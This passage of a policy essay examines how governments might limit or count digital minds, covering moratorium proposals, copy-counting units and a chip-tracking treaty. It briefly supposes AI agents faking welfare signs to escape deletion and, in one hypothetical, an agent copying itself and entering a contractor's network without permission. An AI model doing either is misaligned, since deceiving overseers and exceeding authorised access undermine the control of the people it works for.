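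This difference matters a great deal for digital minds, because training a model costs far more than copying it. If Europe required developers to leave out the mind-like features that Saad wants them to avoid, a developer might train one model without those features and sell it everywhere. But if Europe capped the number of copies, the developer could obey the cap there and run as many copies as it liked elsewhere, at almost no extra cost. A large market's limits on the kinds of minds developers create are therefore more likely to spread than its limits on the number of minds.

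A large market can still try to cut off foreign providers, as the United States did with online gambling. Many gambling sites operated from small places such as Antigua and Gibraltar. In 2006 Congress barred payments to illegal gambling sites. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company, lost more than half its stock-market value in a day and left the American market. Its rival PokerStars kept taking American players until prosecutors seized its web address in 2011. Antigua had challenged the American restrictions at the World Trade Organization. In 2005 the organization accepted that a country may ban such services to protect public morals, but found that the United States had favoured its own horse-racing firms.

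A similar payments ban could keep a foreign firm's copied lawyers out of a large market, if anyone could detect their work. Gamblers know when they are betting, but a client might not be able to tell whether a contract was drafted by an illegal copy, a human or ordinary software. Customs inspectors have a comparable problem with goods banned because of how they were made, and they rely on certificates from the place of production. For digital minds, those certificates could have to come from a country whose government had no interest in counting the copies in its data centres.

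## What would a limit forbid, and what would it count?

To certify that a data centre ran only legal copies, an inspector would have to know which programs were digital minds, and where one mind ended and the next began. Most proposals for a limit leave at least one of these questions open.

### Proposals to stop or restrict digital minds

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. Metzinger argues that nobody should risk a large increase in the world's suffering without very good reasons, and that conscious machines could cause such an increase, which might be irreversible. Nobody can calculate the risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or of what suffering would be in a machine. The argument holds even if conscious machines are unlikely, as long as nobody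 can rule them out.

The 2050 end date was provisional, because Metzinger also wanted governments to fund research on artificial suffering, which might lead them to refine the ban, end it early or extend it. As a start, he set out four conditions that he thinks any suffering being must meet. One is consciousness, and another is a conscious model of oneself, without which a being could not experience the suffering as its own. Engineers could prevent suffering by blocking any one of the four, so a later ban might cover only systems that could meet them all. Metzinger admits that this research could produce the first machine that suffers.

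The word "knowingly" would matter a great deal in a law, because a company that trains an AI agent for office work is not aiming at consciousness and can deny knowing of any risk if it never investigates whether the agent is conscious. The ban also applies to research. Starting another million copies of an existing conscious system would not be research, so the ban as worded might not stop it.

*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the moratorium as Metzinger formulated it, claiming that his argument contains a category error. *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a ban, at least in the short and medium term. It cites a Sentience Institute survey in which 69% of respondents favoured a global ban on developing sentience in robots and AIs. But the post also describes how a ban could backfire.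 If governments enforced it only in some places, careful laboratories would obey it, leaving careless ones to create the first sentient machines. A company that suspected it had already made one might keep quiet to avoid punishment, and would then find it hard to treat the machine better.

A much broader group has endorsed a related idea by signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The more than 900 people who have signed it include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, counts 33 principles in it. One is that AI systems should not be granted legal personhood and "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Another is that they should not be designed so that they can replicate themselves.

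*The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, another forum post, interprets the personhood principle as a call not to build sentient AI. Its author can only guess at the reasons, because the drafters met in private, and thinks such a decision should come from international discussion rather than "a bunch of Westerners in New Orleans". The author adds that sentience might emerge without anyone designing it. The declaration has no legal force and does not define what would make a system deserve personhood. Its principle on replication would not stop a company from making the copies itself.

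Bostrom and Shulman hope that superintelligent digital minds will eventually thrive, but they want governments to regulate reproduction so that nobody creates minds whose lives would not be good enough. They think creators should make minds that are likely to approve of having been created, and should avoid making miserable minds even if those minds would approve, since a designer could build in the approval. To enforce such rules on private computers, they suggest an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It could search the computer, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else.

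Other proposals would set minimum design standards. A sentient digital mind would have to be able to express its interests accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that it wanted to leave its situation. Simulating a living person would require that person's consent. The consent rule would be the easiest to apply, because an inspector could ask whose brain or records a program came from without deciding whether the program was conscious. But it would hardly limit the number of digital minds, since one person could consent to a million copies.

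Of all these proposals, design standards are the most likely to spread from one large market to others. A national ban on research might only send the researchers abroad.

### Prevention, protection and integration

Saad uses "digital mind" for an AI system that merits moral consideration for its own sake, or is at least a candidate for it. In Meditations on Digital Minds, Saad distinguishes three aims governments could have. Preventive governance tries to stop people from creating digital minds. Protective governance shields existing ones from mistreatment, such as pointless suffering or arbitrary destruction. Integrative governance gives them a place in society, perhaps with rights to own property, sign contracts or vote.

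Only prevention is meant to limit the number of digital minds, and protection and integration could increase it. If a law forbade deleting any AI agent that shows certain signs of having interests, agents that would benefit from the protection would have a reason to fake those signs, or to acquire them if faking didn't work. Saad warns that the protected population could become too large to protect. Integration would also give digital minds a political motive to multiply, because they could do so to win votes.

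Saad favours prevention for now. People seem likely to mistreat digital minds, some from indifference and others because they don't know what such minds need. Prevention would also be easier to design than the other two policies, and it might appeal both to people who worry about digital minds and to people who care only about humans. Protection without further rights might not satisfy anyone for long. Today's leading models already reason and plan so well that, if they turned out to matter morally, they would probably have many interests besides being spared cruelty.

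A commenter on Saad's post objects that digital minds may well enjoy their lives, in which case preventing them is a waste. Metzinger would give less weight to this, because he thinks reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.

In Meditations on Digital Minds, Saad divides the conditions that could end prevention into four kinds:

- Lower risks, for example of suffering on a large scale or of digital minds interfering with AI safety.
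- Better technology, such as reliable ways to monitor an AI system's welfare by examining its internal workings.
- More knowledge, including enough agreement among experts about which systems are digital minds and whether their lives would be good.
- Social change, such as democratic support for another policy, institutions to protect digital minds or an international agreement on their treatment.

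Saad does not choose among these conditions, and some would be hard to write into law. For example, a government that waited for experts to agree would first have to decide who was an expert. Saad also suggests stricter conditions if the decision would be hard to reverse. It probably would be, because a new ban could not recall all the files of digital minds that developers had already released. If each country decided for itself when the conditions held, the least cautious country would end prevention first.

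### Ways to prevent digital minds without a ban

In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad lists several ways to make digital minds less common without outlawing them. All depend on "moral patiency markers", Saad's term for features that suggest a system matters morally. These may include certain feedback loops in how a system processes information. If some theories of consciousness are right, they also include a "global workspace", which makes information available to the whole system at once.

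The last column of the table shows what each measure could probably achieve in a single country, given how far a state's power reaches. Saad does not assess this for each measure.

| Measure | How it would work | What one country could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Charge more for systems with more markers, perhaps adjusted for how widely developers use them | Tax sales at home, but not copies that work for clients abroad |
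| Subsidy | Pay developers to build competitive systems without markers | Pay for designs that foreign firms might adopt |
| Liability and insurance | Make developers pay for mistreatment, as judged by outside evaluators | Penalise firms that have assets there |
| Evaluations | Test each model before release, with further tests if it has many markers | Delay release in its own market |
| Licences | Require permission to release systems above a threshold, with stricter terms at higher levels | Keep unlicensed systems out of its market, if it can detect them |
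| Monitoring | Make developers record and report how they treat systems above a threshold | Inspect records held by firms it can penalise |
| Research | Look for ways to train capable systems without markers | Publish methods that anyone can use |

The tax could depend on the number of copies. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a system matters morally, and the yearly tax on each copy is $1,000 multiplied by that chance. A developer running a million copies owes $100 million a year. If the developer removes enough markers to lower the estimate to 2%, it owes $20 million and can still run a million copies. That is a good result if the new system is less likely to suffer, but not if the developer has only hidden the evidence.

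Evaluations and licences would usually apply once to each model. A developer that passed could run as many copies as it liked, unless the licence capped the number. The requirements might still discourage developers from creating digital minds, because a model with few markers could go on sale immediately. For models with more markers, Saad's suggested licence terms are fairly cheap to meet. A developer might have to keep the model's file, give the model a way to leave a situation, and interview it about its welfare.

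The research would need the least from governments. A company could tell its engineers to choose the design with fewer markers when two are otherwise equally good. It could also look for ways to stop markers from emerging during training, or assign AI systems to that search. As far as Saad knows, nobody spends anything on this. Saad would be "delighted" if the leading companies committed 0.01% of their AI research budgets to prevention, which is $1 million for every $10 billion. Spending so little would not put a company or country at a disadvantage, although using the resulting methods might.

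Saad acknowledges that the taxes, subsidies and liability rules have no serious political support today. They might gain some if digital minds became a mainstream issue, and Saad thinks they would have a better chance than a ban.

### Why most experts oppose early laws

Between February and April 2026, researchers who want to establish digital minds governance as a field interviewed 29 people whose work suggested they would have useful views on it: nine philosophers, five legal scholars, five people from non-profits and field-building, four consciousness or cognitive scientists, four policy specialists and two researchers at AI companies. Most interviews lasted about an hour, and not everyone answered the same questions. The group leaned towards people involved in AI safety in the United States and Britain, so it was not a representative sample of experts.

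Almost all the interviewees opposed legislation on digital minds for now. A few had mixed views, and one supported it. Opponents pointed out that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious or which policies would help them. A bad law might be hard to reverse and might make AI systems harder to control. Some thought that campaigning too early could damage the field's credibility or provoke a backlash, and that major laws to protect AI welfare could seem undemocratic while most voters showed little interest. All 27 who discussed the American bills against AI personhood had concerns about them, although many doubted the bills would have much effect.

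The interviewers also raised the idea of experts coordinating across countries, and all 25 people who discussed it thought it seemed like a good strategy. This is consistent with their caution about laws, because sharing research does not bind anyone and experts can change their minds. Coordination could help governments agree on definitions later, but it would not limit the number of digital minds. The interviewers were already planning such a project, which may have affected how they presented the idea. The interviewers also knew of very few researchers in China who work on these questions, though any worldwide limit would need China's consent.

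### No accepted test for a digital mind

A law that applied only to conscious systems would be very hard to enforce, because there is no accepted test for consciousness. Lawmakers would have to use observable signs instead, which developers could then remove.

Shiller's forecasting method includes a scale that shows how easily this could happen. It scores a system from 1 to 3 on each of five traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. The total is squared and divided by 225, so a system with top marks scores 100%. Suppose a law covered every system that scored at least 50%. An AI agent with 3 for intelligence and 2 for each other trait would total 11 and score 54%, so the law would cover it. If its developer made its personality less consistent between conversations, that trait could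 drop to 1, which would lower the score to 44% and exempt the agent. It could still do the same work, and the change would provide no evidence about whether it can suffer. Shiller designed the scale for forecasting, but any law with a threshold would have a similar weakness.

Saad discusses this "gaming problem" in *Some preconditions for effective digital minds governance*. Saad argues that developers could game tests of a system's internal structure by redesigning the system. Such tests are often suggested because a language model can easily imitate the behaviour of a conscious being but usually can't redesign itself. If the law protected every agent with a certain internal feature from deletion, companies that wanted to delete agents freely would look for designs that worked just as well without that feature. The feature might then become worse evidence of a mind than it was before the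 law.

Companies could also influence which signs the law uses. Saad calls this "indicator tampering" and gives the example of a company that funds research in favour of signs it can change cheaply. After a public scandal about the abuse of an AI system, such a company might alter its user interface to make the system look well treated, without changing the expensive parts.

Saad suggests that better engineering could avoid some disputes about definitions. If one legislator thinks that what matters is desires and another thinks it is consciousness, developers could limit themselves to building systems that have both or neither. The two legislators would then agree about every system, though for different reasons. But developers could follow this rule only if they could tell which systems were conscious, and nobody can yet.

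Emulations would be easier to define, because a law could refer to how they are made. It could cover any program built from a scan of a particular person's brain, so an inspector would need records of the scan instead of a theory of consciousness. But a company could get around even this rule by training an ordinary AI model on an emulated lawyer's work and selling only the model.

### How many minds are in one data centre?

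An inspector with a perfect test for digital minds would still not know how many there were. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which work with other companies' systems and a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because one or more of the AI systems used a defence contractor's network without permission. The original and its copies might count as one culprit or 18, and the small agents no longer exist.

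A simpler case shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose an operator uses one model on one cluster of chips to hold 1,000 conversations, each with its own memory. It pauses 500 of them and saves their memories. It then merges two of the running conversations by combining their memories in a new conversation and deleting the originals. Finally, it uses the spare chips to run the remaining conversations about twice as fast. In the table, one unit of computation is the amount a conversation uses at normal speed.

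| What the law counts | At the start | After pausing 500 | After merging two | After speeding up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running conversations | 1,000 | 500 | 499 | 499 |
| Memories, running or paused | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 999 |
| Units of computation | 1,000 | 500 | 499 | 1,000 |

If the law allows each operator 600 digital minds, its effect depends on which row it uses.

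A cap on models does nothing here. The operator has one model and could add 599 more, each with any number of conversations.

If the law capped running conversations at 500, an operator running 1,000 would break it until it paused half of them. The operator could also comply by splitting the conversations into two groups that take turns every second. No more than 500 would run at once, but all 1,000 users would still get their answers, more slowly.

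A cap on memories is much stricter, and the operator exceeds it at every stage. To comply at the last stage, it would have to delete 399 memories or send them abroad. If each memory belonged to a being with an interest in surviving, the law would encourage the operator to kill those beings. Merging could also raise this count. If the operator had kept the two originals, there would be 1,001 memories.

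Under a cap of 600 units of computation, the operator is over the limit at the start, under it after the pause and over it again after the speed-up. It could keep all 1,000 conversations running within the cap by slowing each to 60% of normal speed, because such a cap limits total computation and not the number of minds.

Philosophers disagree about which unit, if any, corresponds to a mind. Hardware is a poor guide. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that a single conversation can pass from a server in New York to one in Texas and then one in California, while each chip handles several conversations at once. If those servers were in three countries, each government could claim that the mind was in one of the other two.

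Beckmann and Butlin consider the model as it runs in one conversation a strong candidate for a mind, because it carries a lot of information forward from one step to the next. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction that follows the first hundred words or word fragments draws on 64,000 links to them. On this view, the cluster starts with 1,000 candidates, and a conversation would involve two minds if the operator switched to another model halfway through. The philosopher David Chalmers would still count one, because he identifies the mind with the whole thread of the conversation. Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks the links between steps are too weak to support any lasting mind, so the partner a user seems to be talking to is an illusion.

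The answer might also be a single mind. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes a proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, in work for Anthropic, to give moral consideration to the assistant character that a model plays instead of to the underlying model. If the same character appears in all 1,000 conversations and counts as one individual, the cluster contains one mind. Shiller's forecasts count the roles that AI systems fill from the user's point of view. If each conversation were with a different user's virtual friend, Shiller would count 1,000, even if half of them were paused.

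Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid the philosophical question by creating "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI systems would run. The law would recognise a contract or payment only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate, so each could be traced to a human owner. The AI managers would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, because others might waste the corporation's money. Arbel and colleagues expect that each corporation would, over time, behave like a single agent that fines can deter. This could help a court decide who should pay for the break-in, but it would not limit the number of copies, since one corporation could run millions. Ohio's bill on AI personhood would also rule out the proposal in that state.

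A legislature would probably need different counts for different purposes. Elections require a list of individual voters and a rule for their votes when one splits or two merge. A law against killing digital minds would have to protect saved memories, although *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) treats the moral significance of pausing or copying an AI system as an open question. For suffering, running time and speed matter as well as numbers. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, and that a mind running twice as fast has twice as much experience per hour. Wages depend on how much work the copies do. Of the four measures, computation is the closest to the amount of work, though better software can do more work with the same computation. It is also the only measure an inspector could estimate from a building's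 chips and electricity use, without examining the programs.

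## Would a treaty on chips and computing power limit the number of minds?

A treaty could limit the number of digital minds by limiting the chips that run them. The treaties drafted so far are instead meant to stop anyone from building dangerously capable AI. They restrict the training of new models but mostly leave owners free to run as many copies of a permitted model as their chips allow. But the most detailed draft describes at length a system for tracking chips, which could also help enforce a limit on copies.

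### What the proposed agreement would do

That draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary and describes its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

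The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first hold the only two seats on its Executive Council. The council could act only when both agreed, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the system day to day. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a fifteen-country council that included the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decided most matters by majority vote. The newer version is probably easier for the two leading AI powers to accept, because other countries could never outvote either of them.

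The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes a "systemic risk". This limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4×10^24 operations to train. Existing models could receive up to 10^23 operations of further training. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

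To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips were. The agreement's unit of computing power is the H100, an Nvidia chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Within 120 days, each country would have to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the coalition normally could not buy them.

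Better training methods would soon make a cap on training operations ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three every year. Their proposed agreement would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient, spreads it across scattered chips or improves the chips themselves. Governments would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers at the top AI companies, which employ about 5,000 of them.

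Registered sites would have inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power meters. If someone suspected a secret site, the coalition could order a "challenge inspection", and the country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Both the United States and China would have to approve each of these inspections, so either could block one on its own territory. Each would therefore also rely on its own satellites and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

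Penalties would begin with extra monitoring, the surrender of chips and economic sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that never joined. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues would allow force only to prevent superintelligence, so members could not use it against a country just for running too many digital workers, and few governments would bomb a data centre to protect wages anyway.

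Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They sketch six stages leading to it. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 would belong to the early stages.

### Why a cap on training does not cap copies

Suppose a model needs 2×10^11 operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. By a common rule of thumb, it has about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a developer could train it on 1.7 trillion tokens without going over 10^24 operations. At 10 tokens a second, faster than anyone talks, one copy uses 2×10^12 operations a second. A chip that delivers 3×10^14 operations a second, about 30% of an H100's rated speed, can therefore run

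3×10^14 ÷ (2×10^11 × 10) = 150 copies.

A million of these chips can together run 150 million copies of the model and perform 10^24 operations every 56 minutes. The agreement would forbid a developer from using more than 10^24 operations to train the model, but the owner could then use that many every hour to run it, for years.

The figure of 150 copies per chip is only a rough guide. Each copy needs memory for its conversation. In Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 gigabytes, so an H100, with 80 gigabytes, could hold only two of them even if the model itself took up no room. Newer designs need much less memory. Agents also read, and if a copy reads nine tokens for every one it produces, the million chips can run only about 15 million copies. Idle time raises the number. If each copy is a virtual friend that is active for six hours a week, the same chips can serve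 4.2 billion of them, although whether a paused friend counts depends on the law's unit of counting. The calculation also assumes that somebody supplies the electricity and wants the copies' work.

A cap on training could even raise the number of copies. If half of the million chips had been training new models, a ban would free them to run 75 million more copies of existing ones. Companies that could no longer build better models might compete by running more copies of the best legal model.

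*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a forerunner of the MIRI agreement, also drew the line at 10^24 operations, but it proposed to ban possessing and using systems above that line as well as developing them. A company could therefore run no copies of DeepSeek-R1 under that treaty, but millions under the MIRI agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the line by mid-2025. They think governments could not stop people from using those that developers had released for anyone to download.

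Neither treaty would cap the 150 million copies in the example, because the model is below the computing threshold. Miotti's treaty would require the model's users to follow safety rules, which begin at 10^21 operations. It also separately bans human-level AI and defines AI to include systems "designed to think or act like a human", so it would probably rule out emulations altogether.

### How a limit on chips could limit copies

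The same arithmetic shows what a government would have to control. The largest number of copies that can run at once is

N = C × r ÷ k,

where C is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip performs per second, and k is the number each copy needs per second.

The MIRI agreement provides ways to reduce both C and r. Its council could limit yearly production of AI chips to enough to replace old ones and allow only modest growth. The technical body could restrict how fast chips run, and the council might be able to shut chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues included these powers to stop a country from hoarding chips or training models in secret. But if the council halved C or r, an owner would have to run half as many copies or run them all at half speed.

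The term k would be hard to control. If better software cut the computing power each copy needs by a factor of three every year, as has happened with training, a million chips could run 243 times as many copies after five years. To keep the number at 150 million, the council would have to reduce the world's stock to about 4,100 chips. The computing power each copy needs might not fall that fast, and the agreement's restrictions on research would slow the decline, since they cover better ways of running models as well as training them. The research restrictions would therefore do more to limit the number of copies than the cap on training.

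Owners could also lower k by switching to smaller models. By the same calculation, about 2,100 copies of a model the size of Llama-2 7B, the benchmark in Shiller's forecasts, would fit on a chip. A limit on chips would still restrain the total amount of work, which is what matters for wages, but it could lead to a larger number of simpler minds.

A cap on chips would constrain emulations much more tightly. If each needed 10^15 operations a second, Shiller's figure for a human brain, the million chips could run 300,000 of them. Memory might reduce that number further. At one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, a single emulation would fill the memory of 1,250 H100s, so the million chips would hold only 800. Engineers would no doubt look for more compact ways to store a brain, but a cap could limit emulations while doing little to limit AI agents.

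A cap on chips would also limit their other uses, such as weather forecasting and drug research. To limit only digital minds, inspectors would have to know what each chip was running. The agreement includes a method that might help, in which operators declare their workloads and inspectors rerun some of them to see whether the results match. An operator could declare how many copies it ran, and inspectors could check a sample. But if a copy suffered during its work, rerunning the work would probably repeat the suffering.

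Scher and colleagues chose not to go this far. They say that controls on running models "would require more invasive measures" than controls on training, because it is easier to see that someone is creating a new AI than what an existing one is doing. One of their simplest checks depends on letting copies run. Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, so inspectors could install slow cables that allow the chips to run models but not train them.

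Their reasoning rested on the AI models of 2025, which did not seem to them capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They warned that once AI could do a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would have to control running models as well as training them. OpenAI now points to early evidence that AI is speeding up such research. Governments that negotiated the agreement today might therefore need to monitor running models for safety reasons alone, and the same inspectors could check compliance with a limit on copies.

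### Emma the Emulation

A ban on one kind of AI could encourage investment in another. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI causes a series of disasters in the late 2030s, including cyberattacks, drone wars and mass unemployment. Governments unite to ban any system more advanced than GPT-7, the leading model of 2030. Companies keep improving models of GPT-7's size, but these never reach human-level intelligence.

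By 2080, after decades of progress in brain imaging, emulation looks like the best way to get there. The research is legal because, by the official benchmarks, it involves nothing more advanced than GPT-7. A company called OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma. At first she can barely think, so the company adjusts her by trial and error, through the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, until her thoughts become coherent.

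Bradley and Saad wrote the story to examine how a company might wrong Emma while making her safe. They do not offer it as a forecast, and it is not evidence of how much money a ban would redirect. But the incentive is realistic, because a ban on larger models would not remove the demand for cheap skilled labour. They expect that a company that had developed one emulation could soon sell copies in bulk, as with AI agents.

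Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, but they are unsure about other kinds of AI. A law against larger models might therefore lead to AI systems that may not feel anything being replaced with emulations that probably do, which would be a bad result for anyone worried about suffering.

The MIRI agreement would close part of this gap, because its limit is on operations rather than benchmark scores. Its definition of training covers any process that improves an AI's parameters by searching or learning, which would include OpenMind's trial and error. At 10^15 operations a second, a million years of brain activity takes about 3×10^28 operations, more than 30,000 times the legal maximum. The agreement could also restrict connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, but only if that research seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, and an emulation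 of an ordinary contract lawyer would not be superintelligent.

An emulation made from a much better scan might need so little adjustment that it stayed below the cap. But a brain keeps changing its connections as it learns, and the treaty's wording might count that as training. If so, an emulation would need the inspectors' permission to go beyond its first four months of experience, and would reach the ban after 32 years. An AI agent that keeps its memories in separate notes would avoid this, because its parameters stay the same. The wording might restrict emulations by accident, because the drafters were thinking of language models, but they could easily change it.

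Emma might also fall outside the simplest legal definition of an emulation, a program built from a scan of a particular person's brain, because Emma is an average of thousands of scans.

### Which chips inspectors could find

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs substations and transmission lines that satellites can photograph, and it gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites a tenth of that size. To find anything smaller, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, searches and informants.

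The next table combines their assessment with the rough figure of 150 copies per chip.

| Size of site, in H100s | How easily governments could find it | When registration would happen | Copies it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | Day 1 | 15 million |
| 10,000 | Probably easily | Day 1 | 1.5 million |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 150,000 |
| 100 | With difficulty | Day 100 | 15,000 |
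| 16 | With great difficulty | Second year | 2,400 |
| 1 | No attempt | Never | 150 |

The 16-chip threshold makes sense as a limit on training, because a run of 10^24 operations on 16 chips would take two years, even with efficient use of the chips. Joining several small clusters would speed it up, but would require fast connections that the agreement also restricts. Copies of a digital mind don't need those connections, because each can work separately. An owner could therefore spread a million copies over many small sites without losing much efficiency.

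How much this matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Running 150 million copies on unregistered clusters would take 62,500 clusters and cost about $31 billion in 2025 prices. Purchases on that scale would be hard to keep secret, so monitoring could probably protect wages from the largest employers. But it would not help 2,400 minds suffering on a single cluster in somebody's basement.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' factories would see most of the world's supply of new AI chips.

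China is building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. But China still makes fewer and less advanced chips than Nvidia's suppliers do. This gap gives the United States and its allies strong influence over how many copies can run anywhere. That influence will shrink as Huawei and other Chinese firms make more and better chips.

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China by 2025. At 150 copies per chip, these could run between 15 million and 150 million copies. Nobody has a reliable list of these chips, although many are probably in large data centres that inspectors could find.

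Cheaper hardware would make the problem worse. If computer prices halved every two years, as Hanson assumed, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $16,000 ten years later, and far more people could afford one. Better software would have a similar effect. If the computing power needed for dangerous training kept falling threefold a year, the agreement would have to lower its 16-chip threshold to less than one chip within three years. The agreement restricts research mainly for this reason.

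When only a few companies have a model's file, governments can control the model by regulating those companies. Releasing it openly removes that option and leaves chips as the only bottleneck. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to get closer in capability to today's most capable systems and become widely available.

### Inspecting private computers

Bostrom and Shulman want governments to be able to see what happens on any computer that could house a digital mind, including privately owned ones. Their main reason is that an owner could create, imprison, torture or kill such a mind without anyone outside the machine knowing. They compare this supervision to the services that protect children from abuse at home. If most people and economic activity were inside computers, other laws would need to apply there too. A minimum wage for digital workers, for example,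 could not be enforced if nobody could check what they earned.

This is much more than the MIRI agreement requires. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they say that trying would be "certainly not morally desirable". The two groups disagree partly because they fear different things. Building a superintelligence currently takes thousands of chips, so a treaty against it can ignore home computers, but a single machine may be enough to mistreat a mind.

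To address the loss of privacy, Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that forgets everything except whether it found a crime. They suggest making its source code public so that everyone could check what it looks for and what it remembers, which would be impossible with a human inspector who promised to forget.

Even if its code were published, the inspector would be running on hardware the suspect controls and could judge only what it could see there. Bostrom and Shulman concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide, which Hanson had also expected in 1994. An inspector would also need a legal definition of a digital mind, and governments would have to trust it to report crimes but not political dissent.

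The inspectors would be digital minds too, so they would add to the population they were policing. If a billion computers each had one ten-minute inspection a month, about 230,000 inspectors would be at work at any moment. Each would lose its memories of the job many times a day, so a law that protected minds from having their memories erased would need an exception for inspectors.

Rival countries would also have to trust the inspector. If two countries built it together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw in it, as with the jointly built treaty machines that Assadi discusses. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design such machines and the more skilled side could inspect them. This works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough machine. An inspector for a limit on digital minds would probably need at least human-level judgement, so today only a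 few countries could hope to design one.

### What the pacing proposals of November 2026 would do

Leaders of the two most prominent American AI companies have called for limits on AI development, but not on the number of AI copies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and control over how fast the most advanced models improve. He rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

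Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post. The wait would affect what copies could work on, but a company could still start ten million copies for its customers on the first day.

Amodei proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees, which could let them find out how many copies a company is running. Outsiders can now only estimate this number. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips for China. These controls reduce the number of copies that China can run, but the world total may not change if the chips go to buyers elsewhere.

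OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems get and to put safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The Decoder reported that earlier in 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow the most advanced development if necessary. Such a body might one day also limit the number of copies of a model, but nobody at OpenAI has proposed this.

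*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Pachocki's suggestion to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. Lower scores are better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as someone choosing among eight equally likely options. Humans are much worse at predicting text than language models, so an emulated lawyer would probably comply with any limit that today's AI could meet. A limit based on perplexity would therefore leave the same opening for emulations as the ban in Emma's world.

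A model's perplexity also stays the same however many copies are running. One agent has the same score as the 10,000 that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem, although the 10,000 can do far more in the same time. Companies that want to limit what AI can do may therefore need to count copies as well as test models, even if they have no interest in digital minds.

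## What do earlier worldwide bans show?

Governments have never negotiated a limit on digital minds, but they have tried to ban or limit several other technologies worldwide. Some of these efforts worked almost completely, but a member of one treaty ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Five factors explain much of the difference: how much anyone gains by breaking the rule, how easily others can detect it, whether a rule-breaker needs something scarce that governments can control, what countries lose by staying out of the agreement, and whether the leading powers wanted the rule.

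### Human reproductive cloning

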